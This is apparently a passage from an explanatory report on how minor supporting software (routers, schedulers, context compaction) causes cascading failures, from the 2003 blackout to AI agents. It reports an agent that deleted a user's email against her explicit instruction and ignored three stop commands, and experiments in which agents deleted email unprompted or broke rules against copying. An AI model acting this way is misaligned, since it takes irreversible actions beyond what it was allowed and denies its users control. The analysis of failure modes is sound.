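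Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities phoned to warn the operators, who discounted the calls because their own outdated information looked normal. One operator told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 3:42, a minute after the third line had failed. The wider cascade began shortly after 4:00, and by 4:12 the north-eastern grid had split into several isolated sections. Utilities then had to restore power area by area.

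A second supporting program was out of action that afternoon. The regional reliability organisation used software to estimate the state of the grid and warn of dangerous combinations of failures. An analyst had switched off its automatic timer to fix a data error, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Further data problems kept the software from working properly until two minutes before the cascade. If either program had been working, someone might have acted in time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

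### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. Customers can use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to score requests. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine on its network.

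Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file stopped much of its traffic on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built the feature file then began to return many entries twice. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the traffic software had reserved memory for 200. When a file with more than 200 features arrived, the software crashed, and from about 11:20 visitors to affected sites saw error pages.

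The failure was confusing because the network recovered and failed again several times. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part had produced it. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also happened to go down, and staff suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had put an older one in place and most traffic was flowing. Every system was working again by 17:06.

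CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including X. Many people also could not log in to their employers' applications, because Cloudflare's login service relied on the same traffic software. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019. Its account describes the effects on services but does not establish whether anyone was physically harmed.

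The repair overloaded Cloudflare's control panel. Once the correct file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the panel from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30.

### The four questions applied

| Question | Call counter, 2014 | Alarm program, 2003 | Feature file, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depended on the output? | Emergency calls to 81 centres | Operators' knowledge of failing lines | Websites, logins and other Cloudflare services |
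| How much slack was there? | None once the counter hit its limit | Almost two hours before the wider cascade | Room for 140 extra features, then none |
| Would anyone notice a failure? | Callers at once; Intrado about two hours later | The operators after almost 90 minutes | Everyone within minutes, but not the cause |
| Did a substitute exist? | Yes, a second hub | Yes, reading the screens by hand | Yes, an older file |

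A substitute existed in all three cases, and in two of them it worked within minutes once people used it. Most of the lost time went to finding out what had failed. Spare equipment alone would not have shortened that search, and FirstEnergy's backup server copied the fault. Even an obvious failure can be hard to diagnose. Cloudflare's engineers had an automatic warning by 11:31 but needed about two more hours to identify the file as the cause.

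The incidents cannot show how often a minor part causes a major outage, because investigators write reports on failures like the counter that stopped 6,600 emergency calls, but not on the many counters that reach a limit and cause only minor trouble.

### Were these just engineering faults?

An engineer could reasonably object that these are ordinary mistakes with ordinary remedies, such as raising the limit, trimming the trees or checking the size of the file, and the investigators largely agree. The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the 911 outage. CenturyLink agreed to pay a fine of $16 million, and Intrado agreed to pay $1.4 million. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which then set voluntary rules for North American grids, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of the people and organisations involved. Trees brought down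 all three lines at loads below their emergency limits. If FirstEnergy had trimmed the trees, the lost alarms would probably have mattered little that day.

The objection is right about the remedies, but it does not explain why competent organisations had not applied them. At Intrado, part of the reason is on record. The "low level" label on the alarms reflected a judgement about how much the module mattered, and it helped delay the switch to the second hub for six hours. Engineers have limited time and spend it on the parts they consider important, so a part that only counts calls or lists traits gets less attention, regardless of what depends on it.

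Treating every small part as critical would be impractical. It is easier to measure the result people care about, as TCS did. After the outage, Intrado added an alarm based on the share of calls each hub completes over 15 minutes, which should catch a failure whatever its cause. It also raised the counter's limit and began checking the count weekly, but those changes protect only against the fault it already knew about.

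### What AI added

The call counter and the alarm program contained no AI, and retries add load in the same way to any service that can run out of capacity. Much of the failure at Cloudflare also had nothing to do with machine learning. The newer version of the traffic software crashed before the model made a prediction, as any program might when it receives a longer file than it can handle.

Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare wants its model to have fresh features on every machine within minutes. Updating that fast also spreads a bad file before anyone has looked at it. The need for fast updates isn't unique to AI, since a list of known viruses needs them too. Cloudflare now plans to check files it generates itself as strictly as those that come from users, and to add more switches that turn off a product feature across the whole network.

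The older version of the traffic software failed in a way that is more worrying for triage. It kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. The zero meant only that the model had not produced a proper score, but customers' rules for blocking bots treated it as the sign of a bot and would have turned away many genuine visitors.

If the sorting tool in the backlogged clinic failed like this, it might label every letter routine. It would keep processing letters without showing an error, and each urgent patient would join the thirteen-week queue. The clinic could catch the fault by counting urgent labels. It receives about one urgent letter per working day, so one day without an urgent label could easily be chance, but a full working week without one would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. By then about five urgent patients would be in the wrong queue, and staff could still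 find them by rereading that week's letters.

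## Routers, schedulers and memory managers in AI agent systems

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files or sending email, and reading the results. It relies on tools, memory, schedulers and other models, and together they form an agent tool chain. Any of these supporting parts can fail unnoticed, like a tool that labels every letter routine. Incidents and experiments with these chains are direct evidence about AI, unlike the call counter or the alarm program. But the harms they document are poor answers, broken rules and lost email, so any danger to patients is still an inference.

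### The parts of an agent tool chain

Suppose the backlogged clinic has an agent that reads new referral letters every night and books appointments. A scheduler starts the task at 2 a.m. For each letter, a router chooses between a cheap model and a more capable one. The clinic has connected 200 tools, too many to describe to the model at every step, so a tool selector picks the ten that seem most relevant. The chosen model then reads the letter, uses the tools and makes the booking. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long night's work has nearly filled the window, a memory manager replaces most of the working record with a summary, which engineers call context compaction.

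| Part | What goes in | What comes out | A wrong output that the main model cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | A timetable or a trigger | A started task | A task that never starts, because no model is running to notice |
| Router | A request | The same request, sent to one model or server | A difficult letter sent to the weaker model |
| Tool selector | The task and the full list of tools | A short list of tools | A list without the tool that finds a patient's earlier letters |
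| Memory manager | The full working record | A summary | A summary without the instruction to ask before cancelling an appointment |

In the last three rows, the main model receives input that looks complete. It can flag a strange value, such as a patient aged 240, but nothing in the text shows that an instruction is missing. For example, the summary "cancel duplicate bookings, 40 of 65 done" gives no hint that the clinic also wanted to approve each cancellation. Staff could catch some of these faults from outside the system. A count of each morning's new bookings would reveal a task that never started, but not cancellations made without approval.

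### A routing fault at Anthropic

In August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, explains that the company had set up these servers for a new version with a much longer context window. Short requests sent there got worse answers.

The fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers. The change did not alter the original fault, but it unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

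The harm was also uneven. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the server that had answered the first one. Some users therefore got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, which made their reports contradictory. Two unrelated bugs, introduced on 25 and 26 August, added other symptoms, including Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them to such an ordinary change.

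Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The company then planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service, which would measure what users receive, much as TCS's count of emergency calls did.

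On 14 December 2025, a mistake in Anthropic's network routing dropped requests before they reached the models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted 78 minutes, and the fault took far less time to fix than the misrouting in August. It was easier to notice because every dropped request produced an error, whereas a misrouted request in August had still produced an answer.

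### Routers with a safety role

OpenAI also uses a router to help protect ChatGPT users. In October 2025, the company wrote that the router sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had updated with advice from mental health experts. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.

Willison (2025) quotes a statement that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made the previous month after strong reactions from users. Turley said that the router switched models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder points out that the switch was otherwise hard to see, and that OpenAI had first presented the router as a safeguard for acute distress but now applied it to sensitive or emotional topics in general. These accounts describe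 the practice in autumn 2025. OpenAI has since replaced the models and may also have changed the routing rules.

Such a router is safety-critical because missing a message from a suicidal person can leave them with a model that is less able to help. The harm depends on how much better the specialised model handles distress.

Routers for rare emergencies also raise many false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and a router recognises 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 distressed ones and flag almost 10,000 others, so more than nine in ten switches would be unnecessary. People who dislike being switched would have reason to complain. If a company responded by making the router less sensitive, the router would miss more people in danger.

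A false alarm can do harm as well if other components act on it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the chain ends with a formal report to the employer. They argue that auditors mostly test either the language model alone or the whole application, and so learn little about how the parts in between interact. Their hypothetical example also fits a router, because a router's errors appear only in what another model does next.

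### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an agent deleted a large amount of email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She was using OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting email anyway. Her screenshots show that she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

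Fortune (2026) reports that the agent had worked in a test inbox for weeks and then deleted Yue's entire real inbox. But a command visible in the screenshots targeted only mail older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks of successful tests had never exercised it.

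This is her own interpretation, and it doesn't fully explain the incident. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes her response to a suggestion that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current task, which would be a scheduling fault, but none of the accounts establishes this.

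An experiment supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an inbox to an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and told it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. When the record passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the system compacted it. A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions, always after compaction.

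The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). But when the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction was probably not the only cause. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting spam, and repeating the instruction would not change it back.

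### What compaction tends to remove

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions of this kind in long conversations, research sessions and records of tool use. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of them, though one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7% and 98% depending on the setting. Retention reached about 90% in the tool-use sessions with records of 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the records grew. A developer who tests with short records could therefore see a reassuring result even if compaction runs.

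Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a milder version of the same problem in more capable models. One of their tests asks an agent to rebuild a program without its source code. Three rules, given only in the first message, forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, the summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. The loss grows because each summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule.

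The agents' scores gave little sign of the problem. For the two models with the longest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often made no measurable difference to performance. An agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues' summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints, but they suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules even though it needs them to do the task correctly.

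They also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these, far more than in Wang's tests. This may be partly because many of the instructions described the product, whereas Wang's team had planted theirs in unrelated conversations. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

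In the rebuilding test, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so losing the rule doesn't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary, in which case the cheating would cause the loss.

Developers can protect instructions by storing them separately from the summary. The system in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the user's original request next to each new summary. That would preserve the three rules in the rebuilding test, but not instructions given later. Yue's instruction may have come later, since she asked the agent to check "this inbox too". Wang and colleagues instead used a separate program to collect such instructions throughout the conversation and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. A simpler protection would be a mail program that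 deletes nothing until its owner presses a button, so that no email would be at risk if the agent forgot the rule.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

A long task gives every supporting part many chances to fail. If a task has n steps, each step goes wrong independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then the task succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. With 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, the probability of success is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

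If a checker catches and repairs a share d of the errors as they occur, each step's probability of failure falls to p(1 − d), and the task's probability of success rises to (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

| Reliability of each step | No checking | Half of errors caught | 80% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 60% |
| 99% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

A checker that catches 80% of errors raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%. This calculation assumes that every repair works and that false alarms do no harm. It also assumes independence, as does a similar model of a central checker in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026).

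Real errors often share a cause. Suppose sticky routing keeps each run of a 50-step task on one server. One run in ten goes to a faulty server where a tenth of steps fail, and the other nine have no errors. The average step is still 99% reliable, but about 90% of runs succeed, compared with 60% if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. However, retrying a failed run on the same faulty server would succeed only about once in 200 attempts, compared with 60% of the time if errors were independent.

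Shared weaknesses also make additional checkers less useful. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%. If both are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they could still miss 20%. Discussion between models doesn't reliably solve this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which models debated an answer and pressure to agree sometimes suppressed a correct minority.

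Errors are also dependent because one step's output becomes the next step's input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to where each went wrong. Typically, five recorded links separated the original error from the first visible symptom. Most commonly, an agent formed a false belief about the task and passed it to another agent, which acted on it. If the clinic's agent misreads a birth date, it may find no earlier letters, treat the patient as new and book a routine appointment. A checker that examines only the booking would find it consistent with everything in the record.

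In a real system, the 60% figure is too low if errors cluster or later steps repair them. It is too high if the 99% comes from testing single steps with correct inputs, because a step may do much worse when its input contains an earlier step's mistake.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Developers often divide a task among several agents, and information can be lost when one agent hands work to another. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven such systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 records and sorted them into three groups: design flaws (such as an unclear specification), misunderstandings between agents, and missing or inadequate checks on the result. These categories help engineers name failures, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* argues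 that engineers cannot use them to predict which failures a given design will produce.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and programming. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and the same overall computing budget. In the "independent" team, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked it. In the "decentralised" team, agents debated. The "hybrid" team had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

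| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce as they go. Its figure of 17.2 for independent agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. The independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high. *Biological Motifs* compares 17.2 and 4.4 with its own formula for the probability of failure. Under that formula, a team of four could fail at most four times as often as one agent, so 17.2 must measure something else.

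Kim and colleagues also found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for a team's other features. Checking still seems to help, since teams in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But the centralised teams solved no more tasks than a single agent and had a token overhead of 285%.

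Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63% of tasks and single agents 35%, because several agents could examine filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, single agents succeeded 57% of the time, centralised teams 28% and independent teams 17%. Booking a patient from a referral letter is closer to the planning task, because the right clinic depends on the diagnosis and the right date depends on the urgency.

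### Whether stronger models repair upstream errors

The evidence is mixed on the common claim that better models will notice and correct bad inputs. Anthropic's experience partly supports it, since Claude recovered from isolated mistakes so often that tests missed the routing fault. Some evidence on compaction also supports it, since Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.51 of the three rules on average, compared with 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. But GPT-5.4's summaries left out 1.76, so a newer model doesn't guarantee a careful summary.

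AI agents notice tool errors less often when the tool doesn't report them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 tasks involving file systems, travel bookings and similar tools, for 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call returned either an error message or a plausible but false result, such as a number altered by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a false result. The second figure overstates how often they detected the false result, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where no fault had been introduced.

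*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with 12 types of fault. Agents handled tool failures about nine times in ten, but faults in the data only about half the time.

In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models recovered from faults no more often than ordinary models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Telling agents to check every result did not change how often they noticed faults. However, the models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, none of which were near the frontier by late 2026, so the strongest current models may do better.

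AI agents have room to improve wherever they already have access to the correct information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 90% of Magentic-One's failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. A more capable model might well have done so. However, Kraishan reads Cemri's study as showing that most failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the underlying model, and a better model would not by itself correct a badly specified task.

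Greater capability doesn't help an agent when the evidence is missing. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that after a tool returns a false result, later calls may reveal the truth in time, reveal it only after the agent has acted, or never reveal it. If the tool that lists the clinic's new letters leaves one out, even an excellent model will miss that patient, book everyone else correctly and report that it has finished. It could discover the omission only by comparing the list with a second record, such as a count of the letters that arrived.

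## Whether such failures can reach catastrophic scale

If an agent never receives a referral letter, one patient suffers. The argument that such faults could become catastrophic starts with many institutions adopting the same few AI models and cloud services. They then cut spare staff and appointments to save money, and the remaining staff forget how to do the work by hand. When a shared service fails, it fails for all of these institutions at once, and nobody can take over.

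"Catastrophic" could mean deaths in one institution, simultaneous failure across a sector such as a country's hospitals, or lasting damage to civilisation. The evidence for these three outcomes differs greatly.

### Deaths in one institution

Ordinary supporting software has probably already contributed to deaths at individual institutions. VA inspectors concluded that the lost no-show entry in Columbus may have contributed to a patient's death, although that patient's care was also poor in other ways.

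There is less evidence on AI. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant who later starved, but that system was not an auxiliary component because it decided who was eligible. In Minas Gerais, nobody has established whether the priority score delayed Rebeca Molina's transfer or whether an AI model produced it. Still, a patient can be kept waiting by a wrong label, whatever kind of program assigned it. It would be surprising if AI sorting tools in crowded hospitals never contributed to a death, even if they saved more people than they harmed.

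### Failure across a sector

Sharing a supplier mainly changes when failures happen. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a triage tool that is down one day in 1,000. If the tools are separate, about one hospital is without its tool on an average day, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. If all the hospitals share one tool, they all lose it on the same day, about once every three years. The total number of lost days is the same, but no neighbour can help during the shared outage.

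The market for rented computing power, or cloud services, is concentrated, but no more so than it was in 2023. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon 26% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% matches the 2023 figure in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). But quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years, which means much more work now depends on the same three companies.

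For AI models, the best figures come from finance. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports on a survey from late 2025 and early 2026 in which 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI. In the same survey, according to PYMNTS, just over half used Google's models and slightly more than a third used Anthropic's. These shares total more than 150%, so at least a quarter of respondents used more than one of the three companies and may have had a substitute ready.

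A second model is a poor substitute if it makes the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Part of that correlation comes from the questions. Two people predicting a hundred coin tosses would both say 50% every time, and their errors would correlate perfectly although neither had done anything wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and that changing the baseline or the set of models can drastically change the conclusion. A better test for triage would be to give several models the same referral letters and count the urgent ones they all miss.

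Agents built on similar models may also make the same choices at the same time. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that this could cause sudden movements in financial markets even if the agents never communicate. Similarly, if agents at twenty hospitals read the same list of vacant beds and rank them the same way, all twenty may request the same bed while others stay empty.

Sector-wide failures have already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it examined. Most of the affected services returned within hours, and the study did not measure harm to patients. Power failures have had a clearer death toll. *Lights Out* (Anderson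 and Bell, 2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

Geography, repair and improvisation limited the damage in the incidents described so far. The 2014 emergency-call fault spared most of the country and ended once staff switched hubs, and the 2003 blackout stopped at the edges of the failed grid. Geography limits damage less when a supplier can update computers on every continent at once, as CrowdStrike did, though repair is still quick when the failure is obvious.

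A subtle fault in a shared model could last much longer than an outage. Suppose 1,000 clinics have the three-month backlog described earlier and use the same sorting tool, which misses one of each clinic's twenty urgent letters a month. An update then raises that to two. No single clinic would have much reason to worry, since a clinic that averages one miss a month would see two or more in about a quarter of months anyway. But across the country, another 1,000 urgent patients a month would join the routine queue. Specialists would start to see them after thirteen weeks, by which time there would be about 3,000.

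This example is hypothetical, but suppliers do often change their models with little warning. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that financial firms have little control over these updates and little insight into how a model's performance changes.

Simultaneous failure across a sector is well documented for ordinary software, and blackouts show that such failures can cause deaths. For AI sorting tools, sector-wide failure is still a prediction. It is plausible because the tools share suppliers, but the evidence that they also share errors is still weak.

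### Whether people can still take over

Even a sector-wide failure would do limited harm if staff could return to manual work. But Williams and Yampolskiy argue that people who supervise automation pay less attention to it over time, understand it less and lose the skill to take control. A driver whose autonomous car fails, for example, has to take over at a dangerous moment after months of little practice.

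*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered colonoscopies in Poland. Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, so the decline was larger than "6% worse" suggests. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

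Evidence on losing a whole computer system comes from hospitals and does not involve AI. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen et al., 2018) examined 76 safety reports from periods when records were unavailable. In 46% of the reports, staff had not followed the backup procedures or had none to follow, and in 28% the procedures worked. The sample makes backup procedures look worse than they are, because staff seldom file safety reports when everything goes well.

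*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) examined deaths in US hospitals during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. It covered patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers attribute 42 to 67 deaths to such attacks between 2016 and 2021. Working by hand therefore kept most patients alive but was clearly worse than normal care.

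Ransomware can disable records, laboratories and imaging together, so these figures probably overstate the effect of losing a sorting tool alone. A nurse who needs three minutes per referral letter could read the clinic's 400 monthly letters in 20 hours. But if the clinic had relied on the tool to take on five times as many letters without hiring anyone, the nurse would need 100 hours. The clinic would lack the time to sort by hand even if the nurse had kept the skill to do it.

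### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

Perrow thought that better management could not solve this kind of problem. He claimed that any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, because small faults happen often and sooner or later several will coincide in a way that nobody foresaw. He also thought that such systems place contradictory demands on the people who run them. Operators need central control and drilled responses because tight coupling leaves no time to deliberate, but they also need freedom to act on their own judgment because complexity produces surprises that drills don't cover.

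Bianchi and colleagues conclude that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time, although they acknowledged in 2023 that AI had not yet caused a calamity. They add two traits to Perrow's list. AI is easy to obtain, unlike a nuclear reactor, and it is "incomplete", meaning that its accuracy is limited and often drops in a new setting.

Calling an accident inevitable is not very informative without a rate. If a plant has a serious accident on average once in 10,000 years of operation, its owner can reasonably ignore the risk, but 5,000 such plants would have one about every two years. This matters a great deal for AI because it is easy to copy, and a tool that is safe enough for one hospital may not be safe enough when 5,000 hospitals use it.

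Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that had run hazardous operations for long periods with few serious accidents. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Constant training and shared goals let the crew combine central control with freedom to act on the spot, which Perrow had thought impossible.

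Leveson, Dulac and Marais have criticised both schools. They object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, and ignores designs that remove a hazard altogether. They also doubt that La Porte's cases refute Perrow, because air traffic control is loosely coupled by design and its dangers are well understood. This second objection matters for AI because a hospital's staff may have to learn the weaknesses of a model that its supplier keeps updating, whereas a carrier crew practises with equipment that changes slowly.

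Williams and Yampolskiy summarise an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools. An organisation may start out reliable, but a good safety record makes people complacent, and daily practice slowly departs from written procedures. This does no harm while there is slack. When an emergency suddenly tightens the coupling, staff are unprepared and have the kind of accident Perrow described. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since it fits both a long safe record and the accident that ends it.

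In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, several of which began in minor supporting equipment. This history should have favored the optimists, because no accident with a US weapon had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

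In June 1980 a chip failed in a device that passed messages between command centres, and warning screens showed Soviet missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called off the alert after checking the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing.

Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow more than the optimists. The optimists could reply that people stopped all these errors before they caused a war. Both readings fit the facts, but the near misses show that the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. In 1980 the officers had sensors that did not depend on the chip, while a hospital that checks one AI model with another copy of the same model has no independent source.

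### Lasting damage to civilisation

The chip in 1980 was dangerous because it fed information to people who controlled thousands of nuclear weapons. A minor component could plausibly do lasting damage to civilisation in this way if its output could trigger something already destructive enough. A triage tool has no such connection, so although its worst single failure would be a disaster for a country's patients, the country would recover.

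The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower path in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total. Errors can accumulate when one AI system builds on another's flawed output, or when the effects of a fault feed back into its cause.

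Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce each other. None of these comes from a sorting or routing tool, though failing hospitals could plausibly add to the loss of trust. Her hypothesis does not yet predict how much disruption would cross the critical threshold.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. If a health service lost 5% of its spare capacity each year and rebuilt only 3%, it would lose about a third of that capacity in 20 years. The record on repair is mixed. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made the voluntary rules for power grids mandatory, but clinicians at the VA waited more than a year for an alert about lost orders.

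International assessments treat large-scale failure as possible but poorly studied. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, though they say evidence of this in deployed systems is limited. Their chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy rather than failures that spread from one service to another. They say evidence is particularly sparse on how AI interacts with health care, finance and education. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It also describes countermeasures already in use, such as Anthropic's limits on how many agents can run in one session and how far they can delegate work.

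The case that such failures could do lasting damage to civilisation rests on arguments, a thought experiment and near misses with nuclear weapons. No documented failure of a scheduler, router or triage tool has come close to causing such damage. If these tools contribute to the kind of gradual decline Kasirzadeh describes, they are more likely to do so through the loss of manual skill than through any single outage. An outage makes people angry and prompts repairs, but doctors who slowly get worse at working without AI may not notice until they have to work without it.

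## How laws and standards sort these tools by risk

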